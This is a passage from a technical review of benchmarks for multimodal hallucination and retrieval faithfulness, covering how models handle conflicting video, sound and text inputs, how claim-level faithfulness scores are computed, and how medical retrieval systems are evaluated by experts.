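To find out why models fail, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni a written transcript along with the video and its speech. They also removed the speech or the picture. The table gives accuracy in each condition, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Transcript added | Video only | Speech only | Guessing |
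|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speech match the scene? | 93.1% | 55.1% | 53.3% | 49.8% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Is the object visible? | 86.1% | 79.5% | 83.1% | 84.9% | 49.3% | 50% |
| Is the event visible? | 78.6% | 74.3% | 76.4% | 87.1% | 80.3% | 50% |
| Is it happening now? | 85.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50% |
| Before, during or after? | 53.9% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 24.5% | 33% |
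| What is happening now? | 69.3% | 61.8% | 49.7% | 47.2% | 50.5% | 33% |

Poor speech recognition doesn't explain Qwen3-Omni's low scores. Its own transcripts differed from a dedicated speech recogniser's in only about 9% of the words, and giving it an extra transcript did not help it decide whether speech and scene matched. On the last task, where the speech describes an event from another time, the transcript lowered accuracy by 12 points, so the misleading speech had a stronger effect when the model also received it as text.

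The questions about whether an event is visible are a weaker test. Qwen3-Omni answered 80.3% of them correctly from the speech alone and did worse when it also had the picture. The paper's text says accuracy dropped without the picture, but its figures show a rise. Something in the wording must often give the answer away. The same weakness lets models do well on medical image questions without the images. The matching task and the first two timing tasks are better evidence, because neither input alone raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on them noticeably above guessing.

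Models can also hallucinate about sound when there is no picture. *AHa-Bench* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides these errors into semantic errors, acoustic errors, and confusions between the two. A model would confuse meaning with sound if it described a speaker with a flat voice as cheerful because the words were cheerful. Seven open models had difficulty with the benchmark, especially when a question required both semantic and acoustic information. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues) is a larger test covering speech, environmental sound and music.

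### Which answer is faithful when inputs disagree?

If a question names an input, the answer should follow that input. For example, "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" should be answered from the recording, whatever the picture shows. AVHBench, *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* and most of SVHalluc avoid a harder problem by asking questions of this kind.

Suppose a picture shows a cat, the sound is a bark, the text mentions a horse, and the user asks "What animal is this?" No input has priority. If two of the three agreed, a test could require the majority answer. That makes sense when the inputs are independent and about equally reliable, but a caption written after listening to the recording adds little evidence beyond the recording. Sometimes one input deserves more weight than the other two, as a recent scan may in medicine.

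A model could also abstain or report the conflict, for example by saying, "The picture shows a cat, but the sound is a dog and the text mentions a horse." Reporting the conflict is the most faithful reply under the definitions used here, because a source supports each claim. However, it is less useful to somebody who needs a single answer, and multiple-choice tests usually don't allow it. The benchmarks below use different rules, which affects what their scores mean.

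### Replacing one input at a time

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with video, sound and text that all present the same object or event. The benchmark, OMD-Bench, uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, a ticking clock or thunder. People recognised them from each input alone 93% to 95% of the time, so no input was noticeably easier than the others. The questions also require knowledge, for example about a film in which the object appears. Each question has four possible answers and an option to abstain.

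The researchers then replaced the inputs with ones showing other things, covering all eight combinations of original and replaced inputs. Testing 255 questions in each combination, with both real and AI-generated clips, gives 4,080 items. The table shows the average accuracy of ten models on the generated clips, without step-by-step reasoning, and how often abstention was the correct response according to the human labels.

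| Inputs replaced | Average accuracy | Abstention is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0% |
| Sound | 89.3% | 0% |
| Video | 83.9% | 0% |
| Text | 70.5% | 0% |
| Video and sound | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| Sound and text | 68.7% | 0.4% |
| Video and text | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 52.6% | 97.6% |

Replacing the text lowered the score by 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video and 0.7 for the sound. Two inputs still agreed each time, so a model that followed the majority would have lost no points. In all ten models, replacing the text lowered the score more than replacing the sound.

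Al Nazi and colleagues go further and conclude that sound harms most of the models. Their main evidence is that accuracy is lower when only the sound is intact (36.4%) than when everything has been replaced (52.6%). But the two scores measure different behaviour, because the right response is nearly always to answer in the first condition and to abstain in the second. Gemini 2.0 scored 10.2% and 81.8% in these conditions. A model that often abstains when its inputs conflict would be expected to score this way even if the sound didn't mislead it.

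The labels for two replaced inputs raise a more serious problem. Annotators had to choose the option that the most inputs supported, or abstain if there was a tie. When two inputs are replaced independently, the three usually show three different things, just as they do when all three are replaced. Yet abstention is almost never right when two are replaced and almost always right when all three are. The likely reason is that the options always include the answer for the original object but may not include one for a replacement.

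A model can therefore use the options to work out which input to follow, but the inputs alone don't show which one is the original. When the researchers removed the options and tested two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy with two replaced inputs fell from about 66% to about 6%. They interpret this as a failure of the models, but it could equally mean that the questions couldn't be answered without the options.

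### Measuring abstention

OMD-Bench compares how often a model abstains with how often the human labels say it should. If Absₖ is the model's abstention rate when *k* inputs are replaced, and Abs\*ₖ is the rate in the human labels, then

abstention calibration error = ¼ × (|Abs₀ − Abs\*₀| + |Abs₁ − Abs\*₁| + |Abs₂ − Abs\*₂| + |Abs₃ − Abs\*₃|)

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 did best on the generated clips, with 15.8 points. The two weakest models, Phi-4 and VITA-1.5, each scored 23.8, only slightly better than the 24.7 a program would get if it never abstained.

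These are Gemini 2.0's abstention rates on the generated clips, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They show differences that the average can hide.

| Inputs replaced | Human labels | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 18.2% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 81.4% | 50.8% |

When none of the original input was left, reasoning cut the model's abstention rate from 81% to 51%. Its calibration error still fell from 21.1 to 19.5 points, because it also abstained less in the other conditions. Reasoning reduced the error in this way for eight of the ten models.

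For Gemini 2.0, that improvement depends on the disputed labels. If a test required abstention whenever two inputs had been replaced, the model's error would be about 24.5 points without reasoning and 32.8 with it, so the same responses would show that reasoning made abstention worse. The clearest finding is the drop from 81% to 51%, because the original object supported none of the options in that condition.

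The models' probabilities barely reflected the conflicts between inputs. Gemini 2.5 was right 70.5% of the time when researchers replaced two inputs, but it assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 98.5%. For six of the eight models with available probabilities, reasoning raised the average to nearly 100% regardless of what the researchers had replaced.

### Do models favour text or pictures?

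OMD-Bench suggests that models depend most on text, but Yan, Cao and colleagues (April 2026) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Text-Dominance*. They built 1,000 examples in which an image, a recording and a sentence such as "the bird is squawking" each point to something different. The model must choose which of three options best describes what the example is mainly about, with no right answer and no option to abstain. They count how often a model chooses the option that matches each input and call this the modality selection rate.

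Eight of ten models chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in only 7%, while Gemini 3 Flash chose the image in 82%. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text in 52% of cases. Most models chose the sound in 10% of cases or fewer.

A model's preference between two inputs can change when a third is added, even if the model rarely chooses the third. Given only an image and a sentence, every model favoured the image, including the two that had favoured the text when there was also a recording.

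Yan, Cao and colleagues present their result as a shift from older vision-language models, which relied heavily on text. But the difference must lie partly in the tests, because MiniCPM-o 2.6 favoured images in their test and relied more on text in OMD-Bench. On OMD-Bench, it lost 25 points when the text was replaced and only nine when the video was.

### Sensory and stated evidence

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tri-PvP* that such tests often vary both the modality and the kind of evidence at once. A photograph of a cat is sensory evidence, which they call perceptual, while the sentence "A cat is involved here" is stated evidence, which they call propositional. A model that follows the photograph rather than the sentence may favour images over text, or it may favour perceptual evidence over propositional evidence.

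To separate these, they put statements into the images and sounds too. The text was always a statement, while the image could be a photograph or a picture of a written sentence, and the sound could be a recording or a synthetic voice speaking a sentence. They created 2,000 three-way conflicts about animals, emotions, environments and music, and presented each in all four combinations of image and sound type, for 8,000 samples. The questions were open-ended and didn't mention seeing or hearing. Because no input was more reliable than another, Piao and colleagues consider it correct for a model to report the conflict or describe all three inputs without choosing one.

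The table shows results for two of the five models, averaged over all six possible orders of the inputs. The remaining responses followed two inputs or none.

| Model | Image | Sound | Follows image | Follows sound | Follows text | Favours none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Photograph | Recording | 56.2% | 3.2% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| | Photograph | Spoken sentence | 50.0% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 26.6% |
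| | Written sentence | Recording | 33.0% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 34.5% |
| | Written sentence | Spoken sentence | 24.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Photograph | Recording | 63.1% | 0.9% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| | Photograph | Spoken sentence | 57.3% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 1.2% |
| | Written sentence | Recording | 53.4% | 0.7% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| | Written sentence | Spoken sentence | 46.5% | 12.0% | 24.7% | 7.6% |

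Both models followed photographs more often than pictures of sentences, but followed spoken sentences more often than recordings of real sounds. Piao and colleagues suggest that this reflects how developers train the parts that process each input. Image encoders usually learn to represent what a scene contains, while many audio encoders start from speech recognition. A model that receives a bark and a spoken sentence about a dog may be much better at recognizing the dog from the sentence than from the bark.

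The form of the evidence does not fully explain the preference for images, because Gemma 4 still followed the image most often when all three inputs were statements. In that condition, it followed the image 75.9% of the time when the image came first, but only 17.4% when the image came between the other two inputs. A study that always uses one order can therefore mistake an effect of position for a preference between kinds of input.

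This distinction only partly explains why OMD-Bench and *Beyond Text-Dominance* disagree. It shows that a preference for images can depend on the kind of image, so neither result is a general property of a model. But both studies tested sensory pictures and sounds against stated text, so something else must account for their opposite results.

The length of the text is a plausible explanation for the difference in results. OMD-Bench uses narrative passages, while *Beyond Text-Dominance* uses one short sentence. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed passages may contribute to the effect. The tasks also differ. Choosing what an example is "mainly about" may favour a photograph, whereas recalling a fact about an object may be easier when a passage names it. OMD-Bench also measures the damage from one false input when the other two agree, while *Beyond Text-Dominance* tests which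 of three conflicting inputs a model chooses. Neither study varied only the length of the text while keeping the images and questions the same, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Traces of a preference inside the model

Yan, Cao and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations which input its answer would follow, and so did Piao and colleagues. Their results differ on where in the model this information appears. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, *Beyond Text-Dominance* reports probe accuracy near chance in the first 30% of the layers and a jump to about 90% later. In *Tri-PvP*, probes of the same model came close to their final accuracy within the first few layers. The probes had different targets, and those in *Tri-PvP* covered four subject areas. If the model favours images more in some areas than in others, a probe on the early layers could do well by detecting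 the subject. Neither result shows that the activations cause the preference.

The information may still help detect errors. Yan, Cao and colleagues applied their probes to questions whose correct answer is no and used the predicted weight of the misleading input as a warning sign. On POPE, the average AUROC (0.5 is guessing) across three models was 0.94. On the two AVHBench tasks, the AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.72 to 0.89.

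In the baseline results, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrongly answered yes to about 2% of these questions on POPE, which uses ordinary photographs, and 32% on AHa-Bench, which uses sound. Qwen3-Omni's rates were 8% and 23%. The results suggest that sound led to far more of these errors than photographs did, but the paper cites a different audio study as the source of AHa-Bench, so it is unclear which questions the models received.

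### How do people compare?

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on tasks that use up to four inputs: video, sound, a still image and text. Some tasks require the model to combine information from different inputs. In one, a silent video shows a complete procedure while a narrator describes only the later steps, and the model must name the steps the narrator left out. In other tasks, the inputs deliberately conflict. For example, a video might show what caused an event while a voice confidently gives another cause. The correct answer follows the video, because the spoken claim can be checked against what it shows.

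People answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 72.5% and Qwen3-Omni 44.0%. The answers are short free text, so models can't find them by eliminating options, as they may do on OMD-Bench.

The 15-point gap between people and the best model is only a rough guide. The paper gives only an overall score for people, so it does not show whether they did better at resolving conflicts or at combining information. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and the descriptions of the missing inputs, other generative models produced the images and sounds, and automated filters removed poor items, so some of the questions that people got wrong may be faulty. The process could also favour Gemini models, because they may interpret a scene the same way as the model that wrote the question.

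Tasks with conflicting inputs varied widely in difficulty. The models averaged 33% on tasks with a false spoken cause but 92% on another type of conflict in which the sound also contradicted other evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0% on conflicts that mainly involved video, sound and text, and 89.6% on the most complex ones, which used all four inputs. An average over many kinds of conflict is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will handle a particular one.

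Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86–95% of the failures they analysed to models following one input and disregarding evidence against it. They also found that text received 87–95% of the models' attention weight. This is more consistent with the losses on OMD-Bench than with the preference for images in the other two studies. However, a high weight doesn't prove that the text determined the answer. Replacing the text and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test.

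## How is faithfulness measured when a model retrieves its evidence?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the model's inputs. With retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects some of them, and it can select poor evidence. A model may then report its evidence accurately and still give a wrong answer, or answer correctly from what it learned in training when the evidence is irrelevant.

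### Search, selection and answering

A multimodal RAG system can fail at three points. The search may miss the item that contains the answer, the system may pick other items from the search results, or the model may misread or ignore the right item in its prompt. Two of these failures occurred in the effusion case. The system kept a report about another patient, and the model contradicted a guideline passage in its prompt.

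Some systems use a judge model to select evidence. In *CLIMB* (2026), the judge receives the user's image, the question and one passage, and rates the passage from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity and consistency with the image. The consistency rating might catch the PICC line, because the X-ray shows none. But none of the three ratings depends on whose report it is, so another patient's report that happened to match the X-ray would still get a high rating.

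### Scoring the claims

*RAGChecker* (2024) applies the usual claim-by-claim check to text, comparing each claim with a reference text. The meaning of the score depends on that reference text. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) uses RAGChecker's precision score, which measures correctness as the share of claims that the correct answer supports. Measuring faithfulness requires comparing the claims with the retrieved evidence instead.

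Ji (2025), in *MRAG-Suite*, extends the method to images with a tool called MM-RAGChecker. By default, it takes up to three images and three text passages per question. A judge model compares every claim with every item and chooses between entailment, contradiction and neutral. A claim counts as supported if at least one item entails it. If no item entails it but at least one contradicts it, the claim counts as contradicted. All other claims are unsupported. The main scores are:

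faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

hallucination rate = unsupported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

context precision = retrieved items that entail at least one claim ÷ all retrieved items

claim recall = claims in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer ÷ all claims in the reference answer

Here is how these rules work in the effusion case if the checker treats the X-ray as one more item of evidence and doesn't track which patient a report describes.

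| Claim in the answer | X-ray | Other patient's report | Guideline passage | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a small right effusion | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | Supported |
| A PICC line is in place | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Supported |
| The effusion should be drained | Neutral | Neutral | Contradiction | Contradicted |
| Heart failure is a common cause of effusions | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Unsupported |

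Faithfulness is 2/4, or 50%. The claim about the PICC line counts as faithful because a single entailment overrides any number of contradictions. The hallucination rate is 1/4, and the one "hallucination" is the sentence about heart failure, which is true. The advice to drain the fluid doesn't raise the hallucination rate, because that rate excludes contradicted claims. Removing the patient's own X-ray from the evidence would leave every final label, and therefore the score, unchanged.

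Of the two texts the search returned, the other patient's report entails two claims and the guideline passage entails none, so context precision is 1/2. The score counts the report, which introduced the error, but not the guideline passage, which the model should have followed. A text can also count even if the model didn't use it. If the model had described the effusion from the X-ray alone, the report would still entail that claim.

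Suppose the reference answer makes two claims: there is a small right effusion, and doctors should watch it rather than drain it. The model's answer includes only the first, so claim recall is 50%. Faithfulness and context precision are also 50%, but for unrelated reasons.

### Which source may support which claim?

Judged against the patient's own X-ray, only one of the answer's two findings stands, the effusion. To build this into the score, a tester can list, for each claim *c*, the set of sources *A*(*c*) that may support it:

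faithfulness = claims that the sources in *A*(*c*) jointly support and none of them contradicts ÷ all claims

For findings, *A*(*c*) would contain only the X-ray. For advice, it would contain the guideline passage, the X-ray and the doctor's question. The answer then scores 1/4 if background statements also need a supplied source. MM-RAGChecker gives 2/4 because any item can support any claim, and contradictions don't count once one item entails the claim.

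MM-RAGChecker compares a claim with one item at a time, so it can miss support that items provide jointly. For example, the correct advice that doctors should watch this patient's effusion depends on the guideline for the rule and the X-ray for the effusion's size. A strict judge would label the advice unsupported because neither item is enough alone.

Citations can also limit which sources a claim is checked against. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used three judge models to check 11,943 pairs, each made up of a claim and the video that the search system had cited for it. Support from any other video therefore didn't count. People also labelled 203 of the claims, and their labels can be used to check the judges.

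### Correct evidence, distractors, or both

MRAG-Suite combines eight existing collections of questions. It excludes questions that Claude 3.5 answered confidently without evidence, questions that contained their own answer, and roughly the easiest tenth of the rest. About 25,900 questions remain, three-quarters of them from WebQA, a collection based on web pages and images.

To separate search failures from later ones, Ji tested models with only the correct evidence, with the correct evidence mixed with similar-looking distractors, and with only distractors. The table shows the short-answer scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

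| Collection | Only distractors | Correct evidence and distractors | Only correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 1.2% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Technical plots | 5.9% | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| Slides | 1.6% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| Detailed photographs (Visual-RAG) | 14.8% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Charts | 22.7% | 25.4% | 26.8% |
| Animals and objects (MRAG-Bench) | 30.9% | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| Web pages and images (WebQA) | 17.2% | 15.8% | 15.4% |
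| Scholarly papers | 4.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

For documents, plots and slides, the model clearly needed the right evidence. With that evidence, distractors hurt its performance little, except on plots. In the last three rows, correct evidence made no difference. The model may have answered those questions from memory or by guessing, or it may have been unable to use the evidence. In either case, those questions are a poor test of search. One of the three collections they come from supplies most of the benchmark.

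The low scores with correct evidence also mean that many errors arose after the search. Ji inspected 50 wrong answers and found that in 40% of them, the model had the right image or chart but misread or ignored it. In another 30%, it found part of the evidence and failed to combine the pieces.

The claim-level results are much less reliable. On MRAG-Bench, Claude 3.5 has a faithfulness of 66.3% and a hallucination rate of 48.2%. These should be non-overlapping shares of the same claims, but they add up to 114.5%. Another score, self-knowledge, counts supported claims that no retrieved item entails. MM-RAGChecker's definition of "supported" rules out such claims, yet some published values exceed 50%. In the paper's text, the share of supported claims is about 90% when LLaVA-v1.6-34B has only correct evidence, but in the detailed results this model doesn't exceed 44% on any collection. The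 formulas are useful, but these numbers are not good evidence of how faithful the models were.

Ji mentions spot-checks of the judge but gives no agreement rate. The paper's agreement statistic, a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), measures agreement between two annotators on a different task, deciding whether questions were ambiguous. A proper validation of the judge would also have to allow for disagreement between people. In *M2-Verify* (2026), people who checked claims against a figure and its caption agreed with the dataset's labels only 79.2% of the time on one subset.

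### Declining when the search fails

If the search returns nothing useful, a model that has to rely on the evidence should decline to answer. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) calls this deflection and introduces VLM-DeflectionBench to measure it.

Such a test works only if models can't answer the questions from memory. Moratelli and colleagues pooled about 45,900 questions from six benchmarks and gave them to four open-weight models, with any accompanying image but no retrieved evidence. They kept only the questions that all four models answered wrongly. They then paired each remaining question with correct evidence and distractors, and removed any distractor that enabled any of the four models to answer correctly. Finally, they dropped questions that all four models answered wrongly even with the correct evidence,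 and questions with fewer than five remaining distractors. The final set has 2,775 samples, 6% of the pool.

The filter removes only questions that those four models can answer without evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 27.0% of the questions correctly without evidence, and GPT-5 answered 23.7%. Moratelli and colleagues suspect that the source benchmarks were in these two models' training data, though the models may just have broader knowledge. Their procedure allows for new rounds of filtering with stronger models, and testing current models would require another round.

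The filter keeps a question only if all four models gave a wrong answer, so it removes any question that at least one model declined to answer. These four models tend to guess on the questions that remain, which helps explain why they declined only 1.4% to 7.1% of the time without evidence. It also makes it unfair to compare them with other models in that condition.

GPT-4o labels each response as correct, wrong or declined, and the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. Under the definition used here, however, a model that accurately repeats a distractor is faithful to its evidence, although it has chosen the wrong evidence. Moratelli and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors are of this kind. Their scores therefore measure whether a model declines at the right time, not whether its evidence supports its claims.

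The table shows how often five of the 19 models in the main results declined to answer when they had only correct evidence (and should answer) and when they had only distractors (and should usually decline). The last column is the difference between the two rates.

| Model | Declines with correct evidence | Declines with only distractors | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 76.1% | 49.8 |
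| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 61.2% | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.7% | 88.3% | 46.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 47.1% | 83.8% | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.1% | 13.7% | 8.6 |

Claude Opus 4 had the best result when given only distractors, but it also declined 41.7% of the questions when it had the correct evidence. The difference between the two conditions was almost the same as for GPT-5, so Claude Opus 4 was more cautious in general and not clearly better at recognising useless evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B behaved almost the same in both conditions and answered 83.9% of the questions wrongly when it had only distractors.

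The wording of the prompt strongly affects this general caution. When the prompt gave no instruction about declining, Mistral-Small-3.1 declined 57.6% of the questions that came with only distractors. When the prompt demanded complete certainty, the model declined 98.2% of them. But the same change reduced its accuracy from 57.7% to 9.2% when the questions came with both correct evidence and distractors.

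The published figures for accuracy on mixed evidence don't always agree. Claude Opus 4's accuracy is 32.1% in the main results, but 41% when averaged across the six source collections, weighted by their size. For the two conditions in the table above, the totals match the breakdowns for the two models that have them, Claude Opus 4 and Mistral-Small-3.1.

### When retrieved text competes with a retrieved image

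Moratelli and colleagues also varied whether the correct evidence and the distractors were text or images. These are the results for 266 questions whose correct evidence was an image.

| Model | Distractors | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-1.5-8B | Images | 9.4% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| | Text | 0.9% | 82.8% | 16.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Images | 3.8% | 93.2% | 3.0% |
| | Text | 1.1% | 97.4% | 1.5% |
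| Claude Opus 4 | Images | 35.3% | 50.8% | 13.9% |
| | Text | 28.9% | 63.2% | 7.9% |

They conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. Accuracy was lower with text distractors for all three models. But if the models had followed the text, they should have given more wrong answers, and all three instead gave fewer and declined a larger share of questions. A better reading is that irrelevant text made the models less likely to answer from an image, which is still a failure but a less dangerous one.

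Accuracy was much higher when the correct evidence was text. Claude Opus 4 scored between 80.8% and 84.3%, depending on the distractors. These scores come from a different set of 530 questions, so some of the gap may be due to the questions rather than the type of evidence.

One human rater checked this benchmark's judge, GPT-4o, by labelling 400 responses from four models, and agreed with it on 92.6% of them. That is reassuring for comparing a short answer with a known correct one, but it does not show that GPT-4o could decide whether an image supports a claim.

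### Choosing quotations from long documents

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering* (Dong, Chang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) directly scores how well a model selects evidence. Its benchmark, MMDocRAG, has 4,055 expert-annotated questions about 222 documents averaging 67 pages. Models drafted most of the questions and answers, and experts revised them. For each question, the model under test receives 15 or 20 "quotes", which are passages, tables, charts or figures from the document. On average, only 2.7 of them are relevant, and the model has to write an answer that cites those.

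MM-RAGChecker judges one item at a time, so it could label a correct answer as unsupported when the answer combines several quotes. In one example, the question is how many women in the third wave of a survey never listened to the radio. One quote gives the number of respondents (4,021), another the share who are women (49.8%), and a third the share of those women who never listened (55.7%). Multiplying them gives about 1,115, which doesn't appear in any of the quotes.

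A program compares the quotes the model cites with the annotators' list and calculates F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited quotes that are on the list, and recall is the share of listed quotes that the model cites.

With 20 quotes, GPT-4.1 had the best overall F1, 70.2%. It did better with images (80.7%) than with text (52.0%), and 57% of the text quotes it cited were not on the annotators' list. Some of those may still have supported the answer. A model first selected the list's text quotes from search results and experts then checked them, so the list could omit a passage that makes the same point as a listed one.

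In this first experiment, the 20 quotes always included the correct ones. Dong and colleagues then replaced the fixed set with real search results. The table shows how this affected GPT-4.1's answers. A judge model rated them from 0 to 5 on fluency, citations, coherence between text and images, reasoning and factual accuracy. The last column is the average of these ratings.

| Search method | Correct quotes found | Selection F1 | Answer rating |
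|---|---|---|---|
| All correct quotes supplied | 100% | 70.2% | 4.14 |
| Four search programs, expanded question | 84.9% | 59.9% | 3.79 |
| One search program, expanded question | 78.9% | 57.5% | 3.71 |
| One search program, original question | 71.0% | 54.4% | 3.53 |

In the first row, the search can't have missed anything, so any errors come from selection or answering. The drop in the other rows comes from the search. A benchmark that reported only the last row would not show whether developers should improve the search program or the model.

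Many systems turn images into written descriptions before the model answers. When Dong and colleagues did this, GPT-4.1's selection F1 fell only slightly, to 68.3%. Smaller models often did much better with descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 16.6% with images, while its text-only counterpart scored 45.8% with descriptions. But an answer can be faithful to the description and still be wrong about the image, so tests of these systems have to check answers against the original image.

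Two groups of annotators worked on the same 500 questions, and Dong and colleagues scored each group against the other. The groups reached an F1 of about 90% for selecting quotes, and their answers were rated 4.23 and 4.17. GPT-4.1's best rating with 20 quotes was nearly as high, at 4.14, although its F1 for selecting quotes was about 20 points lower. Revising the same kind of machine-written drafts probably raised the groups' agreement, and GPT-4.1 answered a different set of questions. Still, the comparison suggests that a judge can rate a finished answer highly even when the model chose its evidence poorly.

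A program can compute the selection score by matching the citations with the annotators' list, but the answer ratings require a judge model. The comparison between the two groups validates the annotations, but not the judge model.

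## How faithful are medical answers to the texts they retrieve?

Medical systems that search only text already have most of the problems that a system that also handled scans would have. A passage may be about the right disease but the wrong kind of patient, and experts often disagree about what counts as an error. Few evaluations examine these problems. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers 157 studies of such models in health care from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 30% of the studies tested the search separately, 26% checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers, and 14% did so for individual claims, sentences or citations.

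### An expert evaluation of each stage

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine every stage of medical question answering with retrieval. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. For answers with retrieval, a search program called MedCPT supplied 16 passages from research abstracts, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. The experts made 80,502 judgements.

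The experts judged whether the passages were relevant and the answers complete using a list of 1,925 statements that a good answer must include. The statements for the patients' questions came from answers written by physicians, while GPT-4o extracted those for the exam questions from expert explanations. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements.

| | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All |
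|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Required statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models then chose poorly from the retrieved passages. On average, a set of 16 passages contained about 3.5 relevant ones. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of these, along with 2.6 irrelevant passages, for a precision of 41.2% and a recall of 48.6%. Llama-3.1 had a precision of 43.0% and a recall of 27.5%. It also took 38% of its references from outside the search results, and the researchers could not confirm the existence of 77% of those.

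These scores measure how well a model picks evidence for the reference answer, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. For example, a model might mention a side effect and cite a passage that describes it, but the passage counts as irrelevant if the reference answer doesn't require that side effect. The experts matched references to passages but did not judge whether each passage supported the sentence that cited it.

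### Did retrieval make the answers worse?

With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no false statement fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama-3.1. The share of individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 points for Llama-3.1. GPT-4o's drop was larger for whole answers because an answer contained about 20 statements on average, and a single false one was enough to fail it.

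Six points is a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. At the usual 5% level, this loss would be statistically significant only if retrieval changed the verdict on about 37 questions or fewer. The experts' judgements of truth were also the least consistent in the study. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

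| Judgement | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which passage a reference came from | 0.93 |
| Whether a passage supports a required statement | 0.76 |
| Whether an answer includes a required statement | 0.74 |
| Whether a statement is true | 0.51 |

Experts can agree on most statements even when alpha is only 0.51, because most of the statements were true. If 5% were false, two experts with this alpha would give the same verdict on about 95% of all statements. But they would agree on fewer than four in ten of the statements that at least one of them called false. Kim and colleagues point out that one expert rated all four answers to a question, so a strict or lenient expert would not favour one version. This does not remove random errors, so the findings about search and selection are much more secure than the finding that retrieval lowered factuality.

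The models differ more clearly when their statements are grouped by the relevance of the cited passage. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were true, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. For Llama-3.1, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. GPT-4o had probably learned many of the facts in training and attached citations to them, so a statement could be true even if the cited text did not support it. Llama-3.1 seems to have depended more on the passages, although the topics with relevant passages may also have been easier.

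Retrieval also led the models to omit required statements more often when no passage supported them. Llama-3.1 included these statements 51.3% of the time without retrieval and 44.8% with it. When a passage supported the statement and the model cited it, the rate rose from 50.5% without retrieval to 56.9% with it.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained a filter on the experts' relevance labels to remove irrelevant passages, and they had the model draft an answer and use the draft as a new search query. Here is Llama-3.1's accuracy when the search returned 32 passages.

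| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical part) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest gains over no retrieval were 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. But ordinary retrieval provided 9.2 of the 12 points on MedMCQA, so the remedies added only 2.8. They helped more on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had lowered the score. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, and nothing on the other three sets, where it was already scoring above 85%. These maximum gains are slightly overstated because each is the best result from tests with six different numbers of passages.

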